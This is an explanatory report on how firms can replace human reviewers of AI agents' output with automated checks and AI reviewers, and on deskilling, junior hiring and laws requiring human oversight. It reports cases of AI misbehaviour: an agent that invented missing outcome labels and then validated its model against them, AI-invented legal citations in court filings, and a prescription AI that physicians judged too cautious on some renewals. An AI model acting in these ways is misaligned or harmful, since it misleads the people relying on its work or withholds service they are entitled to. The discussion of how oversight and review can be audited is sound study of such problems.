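Mathematics shows how little review people need to do when a check is reliable. In 2026, AI systems produced computer-checked proofs of major theorems. The checking program, called a proof assistant, accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026) describes this as the purest case of a verifier that doesn't depend on a model's opinion. Nobody has to search the proof for errors, even if it is many thousands of lines long. People mainly need to confirm that the formal statement matches what the mathematicians meant. This takes expertise, but it doesn't take longer for a longer proof.

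The same division of work would apply to the refund code. An agent could prove that the refunds on an order always add up to what the customer paid. If the formal definition of an order leaves out gift cards, the proof will be valid, but the gift card code may still be wrong.

Most work has no such checker. Ding and colleagues found that, of 24 automated research systems, code was available for 83%, but the random seeds or records needed to reproduce a run were available for only 38%. Anthropic chose to automate research on ten known faults in AI models partly because benchmarks could show whether a fix worked, whereas a person judging less measurable work might let errors pass.

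Judging research proposals is an example of that less measurable work. For *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced AI safety researchers to score proposals, discuss their disagreements and revise their scores. They used the confident judgements to build a test of 92 pairs of proposals, in which a model has to pick the one the researchers preferred. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers and 50% for guessing. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of agents.

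With only 92 pairs, each model's score has a margin of error of about ten points, so the models are hard to rank, but the gap between them and the researchers is fairly clear. The more serious doubt is about what the test measures. Nobody carried out the proposals to see which would succeed, so a model that disagreed with the researchers might sometimes have been right. The researchers could also discuss a proposal with each other, while the models couldn't, and a reader of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong doubted that either had enough information to form a considered opinion.

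Models do much better where experiments can settle the matter. In *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), a model designed a series of experiments on a fixed research problem while another agent carried them out. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, matched the best human expert's score with less than half the computing, though this estimate has a wide margin of error. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) reports a similar split in political science. The newest models designed better studies than those a leading scholar had published, but mostly failed to pick better questions.

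A firm can apply this by asking what would prove a reviewer wrong. If running the code or waiting for a measurement would show the mistake, an AI reviewer can learn from the result and the firm can use it to test the reviewer. The firm has little evidence that the AI reviewer is any good when the only check is another person's opinion.

### The work left for people

Someone still has to set the goal and define the check. In the refund case, setting the goal means deciding how to round gift cards. For the check, Claude Code's classifier comes with more than twenty rules about what to block and lets a firm list the systems it trusts. Writing such rules is a continuing job. Gomes and McPeak found that when their classifier allowed an action on some runs and blocked it on others, the policy was usually unclear. Each time they changed the policy, they had to relabel their test cases.

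People also have to audit the AI reviewer. Planting errors takes much less staff time than it does with human reviewers, because nobody has to read them. If the AI reviewer catches 80% of 369 planted errors, the margin of error on that rate is about four percentage points. Planted errors cover only the mistakes that somebody thought of, so the firm also needs to read some of the outputs that the AI reviewer passed. At the invented firm, reading 20 of these a day would take five hours and turn up a serious error about once every seven working days.

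Gorbett and colleagues offer an easier test that doesn't require knowing the correct answers. The firm could ask the AI reviewer whether a change alters gift card totals, and separately whether it leaves them the same. If both answers are yes, one must be wrong. In their experiments, this exposed between 30% and 78% of the false claims that two models both accepted in their written answers. The test can't expose a model that is consistently wrong, because its two wrong answers wouldn't contradict each other.

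Finally, people settle disputes, such as when an agent defends code that the AI reviewer has rejected, or when finance and the product team want different rounding. Another model can summarise the arguments, but it can't decide which department's wishes the firm should follow.

These jobs would take fewer people than reading everything did. Suppose the invented firm spends just under seven hours a day on flagged outputs, five on auditing and, as a guess, twelve on goals, rules and disputes. The total is about 24 hours a day instead of 50. If each person can do six hours of reading or similar work a day and is scheduled for 80% of that, the firm needs five people instead of 11.

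Growth would restore some of the jobs. If the firm produced 2,000 outputs a day and the AI reviewer flagged the same share, reading the flagged outputs would take 67 hours a day and the firm would need about 18 people, assuming the other work stayed the same. But Claude Code and Cursor already return a blocked action to the agent before involving a person. If agents resolved nine in ten flags this way, the firm would again need five people, now for ten times the output. It would need more only if the agents also had more questions about what the firm wanted.

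## Keeping reviewers skilled and training their successors

The people who set the rules, audit the AI reviewers and settle disputes mostly learned their trade by doing work that agents now do. The reviewer who noticed the gift card change, for example, may once have written rounding code himself and spent a bad week finding out why the totals were wrong. Reviewers who have only read agents' code lack that kind of experience.

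A firm can lose this kind of skill in three ways. Experts can get out of practice, beginners may never get to practice, and experts' corrections can become training data that lets agents do what only the experts could do before. The first two make human review worse, while the third makes it less necessary, which hurts the expert but usually helps the firm.

### A stock that practice fills and time drains

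Catalini and colleagues, whose cost curves appeared earlier, model human experience as a stock:

growth in experience = δ × education^γ × (work + σ × simulated practice)^(1 − γ) − d × experience

Here δ is how fast people learn, and γ, between 0 and 1, is how much the skill depends on theory. σ is how realistic the simulated practice is, and d is the share of experience lost each year. The education and practice terms are multiplied together, so education adds no experience if practice falls to zero.

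The "missing junior loop" follows from this equation. Agents become cheaper than juniors, so firms give them the routine tasks, practice falls, and the stock drains faster than it fills. Suppose γ is 0.3, a team loses 10% of its experience a year, and its hands-on work falls by 80%. Its experience, as a share of the old level, would be:

| | After 1 year | After 5 years | After 10 years | Eventually |
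|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing replaces the lost work | 94% | 73% | 57% | 32% |
| Simulations half as useful as real work replace the lost hours | 97% | 88% | 81% | 70% |

The rates are guesses, but the slow start doesn't depend much on them. A firm that stops training juniors will see almost nothing wrong for the first year. Bainbridge described a similar pattern in automated plants, which ran well while their former manual operators were still watching them.

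The equation has no term for what people learn by reviewing, so in the model someone who reads agents' code all day gains no experience from it. This is a strong assumption, and the experiments with programmers described below test a similar one.

### When experts' corrections become training data

The "codifier's curse" comes from a second equation, in which the stock of knowledge that agents can use grows through research and also by

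β × hours of expert judgement

where β is the share of that judgement that digital systems record. Each time the reviewer rejects a rounding change and explains why, the firm gains a labelled example for the next agent. An expert who refuses to explain achieves little, because another expert with similar knowledge will accept the money. Catalini and colleagues compare this to a prisoner's dilemma.

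*To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (Choudhuri, 2026) reports a survey of 331 developers at Microsoft. Developers described writing down their tacit knowledge as context and standards for AI to follow, and learning new skills from the AI. These self-reports don't show whether the developers learned as fast as they passed on their knowledge.

The curse lowers the price of experience, but an expert who has written down the gift card rule still knows it. The firm is at risk later if it has also stopped training juniors, because its records contain only what the experts knew when they made them. When finance changes its policy or a new kind of fault appears, somebody has to produce new corrections.

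### Whether experts get rusty

The best-known evidence that AI erodes experts' skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that had introduced software to mark possible growths on the screen. The software switched on or off automatically according to the date, so some examinations were still done without it. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the software arrived and the three months after.

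The 19 doctors averaged nearly 28 years of experience. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations before the software was introduced and in 22.4% of 648 afterwards. Given the margin of error, the fall of six points could be as small as 1.6 or as large as 10.5.

A Norwegian trial found no such fall. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) covers 5,013 examinations by 13 doctors before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The table shows how often doctors in each study found a growth. The Norwegian researchers counted only polyps of at least 5 mm, so the figures can be compared within each study but not between studies.

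| | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, during the same months | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced doctors | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% | – |
| Norway, 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | – | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | – | 36.3% |

Even with the software switched on, the Polish doctors found fewer growths than they had before it arrived. Loss of unaided skill doesn't easily explain that, since the software should have made up for at least some of it. Something else may have lowered detection both with and without the software. Poland suspended its screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, and doctors may have been more rushed. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the study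 didn't report how long the doctors spent looking.

A doctor with 28 years' experience is also unlikely to forget how to find an adenoma in three months. If AI did cause the fall, the doctors had more likely got used to waiting for the software's marker. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that such an effect could disappear once the software is gone, which would fit their result. But their data are also consistent with a fall of about five points among the experienced doctors.

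*Augmentation or erosion?*, the review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of clinicians losing skill only in the Polish study. The evidence that experts lose skill is therefore weaker than its fame suggests, at least over months. Nobody has followed reviewers for the five or ten years over which the model predicts serious losses.

### What beginners fail to learn

The evidence about learning is stronger because researchers randomly chose who could use AI. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers two tasks using Trio, a Python library none of them had used. Half had an AI assistant that could write the full solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

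According to Anthropic, which published the research, the group with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without it averaged 67%. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance. The gap in scores was largest on debugging questions, which are the closest to a reviewer's job because they ask people to find what is wrong with code. Shen and Tamkin think the group without AI learned to debug by running into more errors and fixing them.

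More than half of the participants had been coding for at least seven years, so the study shows that experienced people also learn less about something new when AI does the work. The study tested them minutes after the task, and the gap might shrink over time. The gap could also be larger with today's agents, which require less thought from the user than the study's chat assistant did. Anthropic sells coding agents and had no commercial reason to want this result.

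How people used the AI seemed to matter. The four who had it write everything averaged 39%. The seven who asked only conceptual questions and wrote the code themselves averaged 65% and were fairly quick, at 22 minutes. These groups are tiny, and because people chose their own approach, the better learners may have been the ones who chose to ask conceptual questions.

*(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing whether people learn from reviewing. In the study, 54 computer science students built a small web game. One group used an agent whose proposed edits they could inspect and then accept or reject. The other group used a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. The agent group produced more accurate games but understood their own code much less. When both groups then had to extend their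 games without the agent, the agent group's advantage mostly disappeared.

The students in the agent group were in effect reviewers, and they learned less from reviewing than the others did from writing. This only partly supports the model's pessimistic assumption, because some students accepted edits automatically, and they tended to understand less. A professional reviewer who reads every line might learn more.

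### Expertise helps only if people use it

In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) watched 20 professionals at a large technology company think aloud while working with an agent for 30 minutes. The study had no random assignment, and the researchers treat its results as hypotheses. Participants had to predict which employees would leave, using data that didn't record who had left. The agent usually invented the missing answers from the same information it then used to make predictions. The resulting model looked very accurate because it was tested against those invented answers, but this didn't show that it could predict who would leave.

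People with more data science expertise scored 51% on questions about their own work, and the others scored 22%. But three of the eight experts scored zero, and the experts who understood little had left most of the work to the agent. Of the 15 finished models, 11 contained the circular error. None of the 11 people responsible noticed it, and four of them were experts. The two participants who recognised the problem were both data scientists.

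Trust in AI didn't predict the quality of people's work, but those who trusted it more were much more confident in their work. So a manager who asks reviewers how sure they are will learn little about how good the work is.

The participants also looked for flaws in another analysis without help from AI. About 70% noticed that it left out everyone who hadn't adopted the tool under study. Nobody noticed that the text explained what a negative correlation would mean even though the correlation was practically zero. People may need separate training in comparing a claim with its evidence, even if they are good at the work.

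### Whether firms have stopped hiring juniors

Beginners can't practise at a firm that doesn't hire them. In a November report described in *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026), the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US calculate that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The two organisations attribute the gap to people firms never hired, and name AI as a possible cause.

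That figure covers workers of all ages. *Execution is becoming cheap, trust is not* (Wu, 2026) cites a 16% fall in early-career hiring in occupations exposed to AI. The fall is relative to less exposed occupations, so it isn't the share of junior jobs lost. Catalini and colleagues cite the same kind of decline, which Erik Brynjolfsson and others found in payroll records. Entry-level job postings in New York fell by about 37% between 2022 and 2024, according to the Burning Glass Institute's *For Young New York Job Hunters, Entry-Level Roles Are Vanishing* (2026).

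AI can't have caused all of this. *White-collar opportunities drive job openings* (Irwin, 2026) shows that the US job openings rate peaked at 7.5% in March 2022, the month the Federal Reserve began to raise interest rates and eight months before ChatGPT appeared. Much of New York's decline also came before agents could do a junior's job. *New data suggests recent grads aren't being hit by AI effect* (Hale, 2026) covers a report that concluded AI was not the main or only cause of graduate unemployment.

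Firms also hired too many people in 2021 and 2022. That could explain a return to the old trend, but not why employment is now 1.5 million below it.

A hiring freeze hurts young people most whatever its cause, because older people already have jobs. The comparison between occupations more and less exposed to AI is better evidence that AI is the cause, since a general freeze should affect both. But software, one of the most exposed fields, had also depended on cheap borrowing and over-hired more than most fields. Openings in fields vulnerable to AI, including finance and professional services, jumped in October 2026, but the overall hiring rate didn't change. A count of openings also doesn't show how many are for juniors.

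Junior hiring should recover as interest rates fall if they are the main cause of its decline, but not if AI is. Either way, several years of weak hiring will leave fewer people with mid-career experience in the early 2030s. Agents may also be doing the tasks that earlier recruits learned on.

### What the remedies cost

The invented firm could have its nine reviewers spend half a day a week writing code without AI. That would cut their combined reading time from 54 hours a day to less than 49. The firm needs 50, so it would have to hire a tenth reviewer at $720 a day. It can afford this because review gains it $7,500 a day at a 5% error rate.

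It is less clear that paying for unaided work would keep the firm's reviewers skilled. In Poland, nearly half of the examinations after the software arrived were unaided, but unaided detection still fell. Either AI didn't cause the fall, or regular unaided work didn't prevent it. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot, 35% of the people assigned to work without AI used it anyway, and about 25% did in the next pilot, despite stricter instructions. The firm would therefore have to switch the tools off for unaided work, as the Polish centres did.

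Simulated cases with known answers let reviewers practise on rare errors more often than their ordinary work does. Ma and colleagues cite research suggesting that people need about seven chances to practise before they master a new piece of knowledge. If one serious error in 100 is of a particular rare kind, the firm's agents would make one every ten working days, and each of the nine reviewers would meet one every 90 working days. A reviewer would take about two and a half years to meet seven, and might miss some of them. Seven simulated cases take under two hours and cost about $160 of the reviewer's time, plus the cost of making them.

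Planted errors can also serve as practice if reviewers later learn what the errors were. But neither planted errors nor simulated cases are likely to prepare reviewers for something like the gift card question, where the mistake was that nobody had asked it.

A firm can rotate reviewers between building software and reviewing it. If they spend one week in five building, the firm needs about 11 people instead of nine, but it gets some useful code in return. Reviewers have to write some of the code themselves, because prompting an agent is mostly more practice at reviewing. A cheaper option is to let people use AI as a tutor that answers questions but doesn't write the solution, as the seven programmers with conceptual questions did.

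Suppose a firm pays an apprentice $45 an hour, or $90,000 for a 2,000-hour year, and the apprentice takes up five hours a week of a reviewer's time, which costs another $22,500. Before agents, the apprentice's work would have covered much of this cost. Now an agent can do the same routine work for far less, so most of the $112,500 is a training cost. Wu proposes apprenticeships in which beginners verify work under supervision. They would learn what the firm needs checked, but Balepur and colleagues' results suggest that they should also write code.

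### Who has a reason to pay

A firm recovers the cost of training only if people stay and are worth more to it than it pays them. If a trained reviewer brings in $40,000 a year more than they cost, the firm needs nearly three years to recover the $112,500 training cost. It makes a profit if a quarter of trained reviewers leave each year, since they stay four years on average, but loses money if half leave each year, since the average stay is then two years.

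The $40,000 exists only if rival firms would offer the reviewer less than the reviewer is worth to this firm. That is likely when the skill is knowing how this firm's finance department wants things done, because no rival needs that knowledge. Debugging is useful at every firm, so a rival that spent nothing on training can offer the reviewer the full value of the skill. The firm therefore has a much stronger reason to teach its own rules than to teach debugging.

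Trainees gain most from general skills and could pay for their training by accepting low wages, as apprentices traditionally have. But many couldn't afford to, and they would risk spending a year or more preparing for a job that agents might take over. Each firm would prefer to hire people other firms have trained, so an industry-wide levy or public money may be the only way to train enough reviewers. Catalini and colleagues want governments to widen access to simulated practice for similar reasons. This is a better use of public money if the skill will still be needed in ten years, but nobody can promise that it will.

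### How a firm would notice the decline

A review team's finished work won't show that its skills are fading. In Balepur and colleagues' study, students with weak coding backgrounds produced games as accurate as those of stronger students when both groups used an AI agent. Yao's study of 10,419 competitive programmers, *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), similarly argues that two people can produce equally good work with AI when one has used it to practise more and the other to avoid practising. Yao's results suggest that supervised qualifying rounds without AI tend to admit those who kept practising.

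The invented firm could likewise test its reviewers without AI, for example by having them diagnose old incidents without the agent's summary. It should keep the difficulty the same from year to year. Otherwise, a lower score might reflect harder cases rather than weaker skills. The catch rate on real work has a similar problem, because it might fall when the agent improves and makes fewer errors.

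Detecting a fall in the team's catch rate from 60% to 50% takes about 385 planted errors in each period, or nearly five months' worth at four a day. A fall to 40% would be detectable within about five weeks. Clinics can measure detection more easily because adenomas are common. Zhou's unit tracks each doctor's detection rate and the time they spend looking, then helps those who find too few adenomas.

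A team's average score on the unaided test can hide for years that juniors are no longer getting the practice and feedback they need, because the veterans keep the average up. The firm should therefore compare the scores of people who joined before it had agents with those of people who joined afterwards, at the same number of years in the job. If the newer group does worse, the firm has an early warning while the veterans are still there to teach.

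### Whether reviewers need different skills

None of this would matter much if reviewing agents' work took different skills from doing it. Few programmers can write the machine code their compilers produce, and software hasn't become worse as a result.

Some evidence supports this view. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026) found that fluency with AI tools was a separate skill, which seniority didn't reliably predict. One participant's company already hires partly on the quality of people's prompts. The study also found that developers could understand code they hadn't written if it followed shared conventions. This requires the agent to follow those conventions and someone to check that it did.

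But the new skills appear to add to the old ones instead of replacing them. *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026) found that AI assistance increased the mental workload of people reading Java code, whatever their level of experience, because they had to manage the AI as well as understand the code. In Balepur and colleagues' study, students with a stronger coding background understood their games better even when an agent had written the code, and a reviewer needs that understanding. The comparison with compilers is also flawed, because a compiler translates exactly what the programmer wrote, while an agent fills in whatever the request left out.

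A large firm could find out which skills matter for reviewing its own work by scoring its reviewers on unaided coding, fluency with agents and knowledge of the business, then checking which scores best predict how many planted errors they catch. Nine reviewers are far too few for this, so smaller firms would have to pool their results. If unaided coding turned out not to matter, firms could stop paying for reviewers to practice it.

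Reviewers will probably be able to do without knowledge of syntax but still need to know how to debug, at least while agents leave faults for people to find. For the gift card change, knowledge of the business mattered most. People also learn that through work, such as reconciling accounts and answering customers who were paid a cent too little. If agents take over those tasks too, the firm could maintain its reviewers' coding skills and still have nobody who knows why finance rounds the way it does.

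## What law and professional rules require of the human reviewer

For some kinds of work, the law requires a person to be involved even if a firm decides it can't afford to keep its reviewers skilled. How far this protects the job depends on what the person has to do. Some rules require only that a person be present when a machine's output goes into use. Others require that the person be able to change the outcome, or be responsible for it afterwards.

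In the refund case, the shop would meet a rule requiring a reviewer to be present as soon as somebody clicked "approve". If the rule required the reviewer to be able to change the outcome, the shop would have to give that person the edited lines, enough time to read them and the authority to send them back. If the rule required someone to answer for the outcome, the shop would have to name a person who would be fined or lose a licence if the refunds were wrong, even if that person had never opened the change.

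| What the rule requires | Cheapest way to comply | Effect on the reviewer's job |
|---|---|---|
| A person is present | Pay somebody to click through the queue | The post survives but needs no expertise |
| A person can change the outcome | Give a qualified person time, evidence and authority | The post survives and can improve the work |
| A person answers for the outcome | Put one name on everything | Somebody has a reason to check, but one name can cover thousands of outputs |

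Poor design can leave a reviewer present but without real power to change an outcome. The University of Kent's *Is a Human in the Loop Enough?* gives the example of software that lets a reviewer approve with one click but requires a written justification to reject.

Governments that called for human control in late 2026 did not choose between these kinds of rule. On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, asked nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. After talks between the American and Chinese presidents that month, China said AI should stay "always under human control", while the US Treasury Secretary spoke of humans always being involved in military decisions, according to Voice of America. These positions differ because a person can be involved without controlling anything. The governments also did not specify how many systems one person may control,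 how long that person needs for a decision, or who is responsible for a mistake.

### Article 14 of the EU's AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, sets detailed requirements meant to give people the power to change outcomes. It covers "high-risk" systems, such as those that firms use in hiring or schools use to assess students. Most software review falls outside it, because code such as a shop's refund calculator would not normally count as high-risk.

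The current text of Article 14 of the EU AI Act, as published by the European Commission, requires the supplier of a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, overrule it and stop it. They must also be able "to remain aware of" automation bias. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

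Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that automation bias is the only cognitive bias the Act mentions. They argue that the causes of this bias don't match the way the Act divides responsibility between suppliers and users. For example, a supplier can describe the bias in a manual, but the employer decides how many cases a reviewer gets each day.

Awareness may not help much, since the students in Skitka's flight simulations followed most of their aid's bad recommendations despite a warning. Article 14 doesn't set a minimum catch rate or require anyone to measure one. A regulator could still ask for measurements, because the article requires that people can oversee the system "effectively", which a supplier can hardly show without testing.

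The article is strictest about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have "separately verified and confirmed" it. Requiring separate checks matters because the nurses in the paediatric hospital almost always followed their two-person rule but almost never checked independently. However, EU or national law can exempt police, border and asylum authorities, which are among the most likely users of such systems.

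These duties do not apply yet because an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. The law firm Cooley dates that law to 27 July 2026. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the duties will apply from 2 December 2027 (originally August 2026) to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education, and from 2 August 2028 (originally August 2027) to AI inside regulated products.

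An employer can therefore delay hiring the overseers by more than a year. If AI systems keep improving in the meantime, the overseers may catch a smaller share of errors than they would have in 2026.

### Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, already restricts decisions about people that rest "solely" on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. The law firm TLT lists three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract, the person has explicitly consented, or EU or national law allows it. Where a firm relies on a contract or consent, people can still demand that a human intervene and contest the decision themselves.

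The GDPR restricts significant decisions about people that are based "solely" on automated processing, which gives firms a reason to add a human reviewer. Under guidelines that Europe's data protection authorities adopted in 2018, the review must be more than a token gesture, and the reviewer should have the authority and competence to change the decision.

The leading case is the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), from the EU's highest court. A woman had failed to get a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave her a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it had only calculated a number and that the bank had made the decision. The court held that the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. As Verfassungsblog (2023) explains, this depended on a factual finding by the German court that a poor score led to refusal "in almost all cases". The court also treated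 Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so it applies even if the customer never invokes it, according to Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*

Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* concludes that human involvement made no difference, because bank staff followed the scores almost every time. That conclusion may not apply to a firm that reviews its own system's output, because SCHUFA and the banks were separate businesses and the court was partly concerned that customers would otherwise lose their right to an explanation. But the reasoning still threatens any firm whose reviewers nearly always agree with the machine.

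Frequent agreement is weak evidence that nobody is checking, since even a perfect reviewer at the invented firm would approve 95% of outputs. The firm could defend itself better by showing which decisions its reviewers had overturned and what share of planted errors they had caught. SCHUFA therefore gives firms a legal reason to employ reviewers and to measure their performance.

That reason could weaken, because in November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 to let a firm use the contract exception even where a person could have made the decision. This proposal is separate from the changes to the AI Act. A lender should check the proposal's progress before planning around the present wording.

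### Lawyers who sign what they haven't read

American lawyers must answer for what they file. Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires a lawyer to sign each filing for a client, certifying that the lawyer has made a reasonable inquiry into the law and the facts. The court strikes unsigned filings. Professional rules also require supervising lawyers to take reasonable steps to ensure that juniors and assistants do acceptable work. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024) applies these duties to generative AI, with the amount of checking required depending on the tool and the task.

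*Mata v. Avianca* (2023) shows how such a rule can fail. Steven Schwartz, a New York lawyer, used ChatGPT for research, and it invented several court decisions. Schwartz wasn't admitted to practise in that federal court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the filing, without reading the cases. The judge fined the two lawyers and their firm a total of $5,000. In *Wadsworth v. Walmart* (2025), a Wyoming judge fined one lawyer $3,000 for generating false citations and two colleagues $1,000 each for signing without checking.

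A fine of that size gives a busy lawyer little reason to check a brief. Suppose checking takes two hours at $300 an hour, and an unchecked brief has a 2% chance of containing an invented case that the court notices. With a $5,000 fine, skipping the check costs the lawyer $100 on average, while checking costs $600. If getting caught also cost $100,000 in lost business, the average loss would be $2,100 and checking would be well worth it.

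In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), a federal judge in Alabama decided that fines were not deterring lawyers, so she removed three lawyers from the case, reprimanded them publicly and referred them to the state bar.

The researcher Damien Charlotin had listed more than 500 cases worldwide involving AI-invented material by the end of 2025. Liability evidently doesn't make every signatory check what they sign. But the list leaves out false citations that lawyers caught before filing, so it can't show how often liability does get them to check.

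As long as courts require a lawyer's signature on filings, a lawyer will have to be involved. That requirement won't necessarily keep lawyers reading every citation, because software can confirm that a case exists, and a lawyer who fears sanctions has good reason to buy it. Whether a real case supports the argument is harder to judge, and an experienced lawyer is likely to do this better than a junior with a checklist.

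### Doctors and insurance denials in California

Doctors can also be liable for decisions they have barely reviewed. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the American insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software had picked out the claims, and the doctors signed the refusals in batches. Cigna replied that the process concerned payment for treatment patients had already received and didn't deny them care.

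California's SB 1120, a law in force since January 2025, bars an insurer's AI from denying, delaying or changing care on the ground that it isn't medically necessary. Only a licensed physician or another competent health professional can make that decision, after considering the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances.

The law therefore specifies both who the reviewer must be and what they must look at. Nobody can consider a medical history in 1.2 seconds, so an insurer's own time logs could expose a violation. But the law sets no minimum time, so an insurer could formally comply by giving its doctor five minutes with an AI-written summary that already points towards refusal.

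The law targets refusals, so it leaves insurers freer to automate approvals. Doctors then spend their time on the decisions where patients have most to lose, but the number of reviewing jobs depends on the number of refusals. If a doctor's review costs $50 and the treatment costs $40, the insurer saves money by approving the treatment without a review.

### Utah's trial of AI prescription renewals

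Utah is testing how quickly it can reduce physician review of AI prescription renewals. In October 2025 the state agreed to let an AI system made by Doctronic, a health technology company, renew prescriptions. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that Utah waived the legal requirements that would have prevented this, and that the federal drug regulator signalled it would not intervene. The system can renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but can't start a new treatment, change a dose or renew a controlled substance.

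The terms are in the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which is titled a draft but was signed by all the parties. Utah has since approved similar trials by Legion Health, which renews psychiatric medicines, and Nolla Health, whose AI writes first prescriptions for acne. The Utah Office of AI Policy publishes Legion's terms, and ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) gives Nolla's.

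| | Doctronic | Legion | Nolla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician review before the prescription goes out | First 250 patients | First 250 requests | First 100 patients, by two physicians |
| Review of every case afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Next 1,000 requests | Up to 500 patients |
| Review of a sample | 5–10% a month | Monthly random sample | 10% a month |
| Agreement with physicians needed to advance | No figure in the agreement | Over 98%, then over 99% | 95% |

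Review has shrunk more slowly than Doctronic's original terms allowed. Seven months after the partnership began, physicians were still approving every renewal in advance, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The state has also tightened the first condition. Each group of medicines now advances separately, after 250 prescriptions in that group and approval from the Utah Office of AI Policy, according to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The 12-month agreement ran to October 2026, and any continuation needs a new decision, which the office had not announced in that document.

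The tighter condition makes sense. If physicians found no errors in 250 renewals and missed none, the state could be 95% confident that the error rate was below about 1.2%. But 250 renewals spread across the 191 medicines on Doctronic's list would average little more than one per medicine.

In the published results for the first five months, the AI recommended renewing 72 of every 100 requests. The first physician reviewer questioned about six of those, and a second physician shared the doubts about roughly two of the six. The AI declined the other 28, and physicians thought it had been too cautious in about nine of them. About three months in, the state had heard of no serious safety incidents but had no robust evidence of benefits, according to the Utah Office of AI Policy's status report, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*.

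These figures measure agreement, which is a poor test of safety when nobody has tested the physicians. The second physician looked only at renewals that the first had questioned, and so could clear the AI of a mistake but could not find one that the first had missed.

A threshold based on agreement can reward careless review. Suppose 3% of an AI's renewals are unsafe. A physician who rejects all of those and no others agrees with the AI 97% of the time, so the AI fails Legion's 98% threshold. A physician who approves everything unread agrees 100% of the time, so the AI passes. Utah could correct for this by planting unsafe renewals in the physicians' queue. It has started an independent evaluation, according to slides in the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, which also report that clinicians agreed with the AI as often as with one another.

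If Doctronic reaches the final stage, it would need 10 to 20 times as many renewals to keep its physicians reviewing the same number. A physician's name would still appear on every prescription, but the state's licensing division agreed not to discipline a physician just for being the named prescriber, provided the physician has no direct contact with patients or their other clinicians. According to the FAQ, licensing standards are unchanged, which is hard to reconcile with that clause. Patients can still sue, and the company must have insurance or set aside its own money to pay claims.

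### Green, Elish and the case for a liable signatory

In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board called for the immediate suspension of the Doctronic trial. The state refused, mainly on the grounds that a physician was reviewing every renewal (Utah Department of Commerce, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns*, 2026), even though the trial's purpose was to find out whether that review could stop.

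In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, a researcher on technology and public policy, examined 41 policies and argued that people mostly can't do what the policies expect, such as spotting an algorithm's mistakes and correcting for its biases. He also argued that the promise of oversight makes flawed systems look safe enough to adopt, and lets agencies and their suppliers pass responsibility to the staff who use them. Green would instead require agencies to show, before adopting an algorithm, that it is appropriate and that the proposed oversight works, and then to submit that evidence to public scrutiny.

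In the IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, the economist Johannes Walter similarly objects that too many people treat human oversight as a "panacea".

Utah fits only part of Green's argument. Its physicians questioned some renewals, and the state also relied on a restricted list of medicines, automatic referral of difficult cases and monthly reports. But the state cited physician review as proof of safety without first measuring what the physicians would miss, a step Green's remedy would have required.

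Madeleine Elish, an anthropologist, uses the term "moral crumple zone" for cases where the person nearest to a technology takes the blame for an accident, even if they had little control over it. This protects the reputation of the technology and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. Her examples include the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the pilots of Air France Flight 447. The gift card reviewer, who has ten minutes for each change and no access to finance's policy, is in a similar position.

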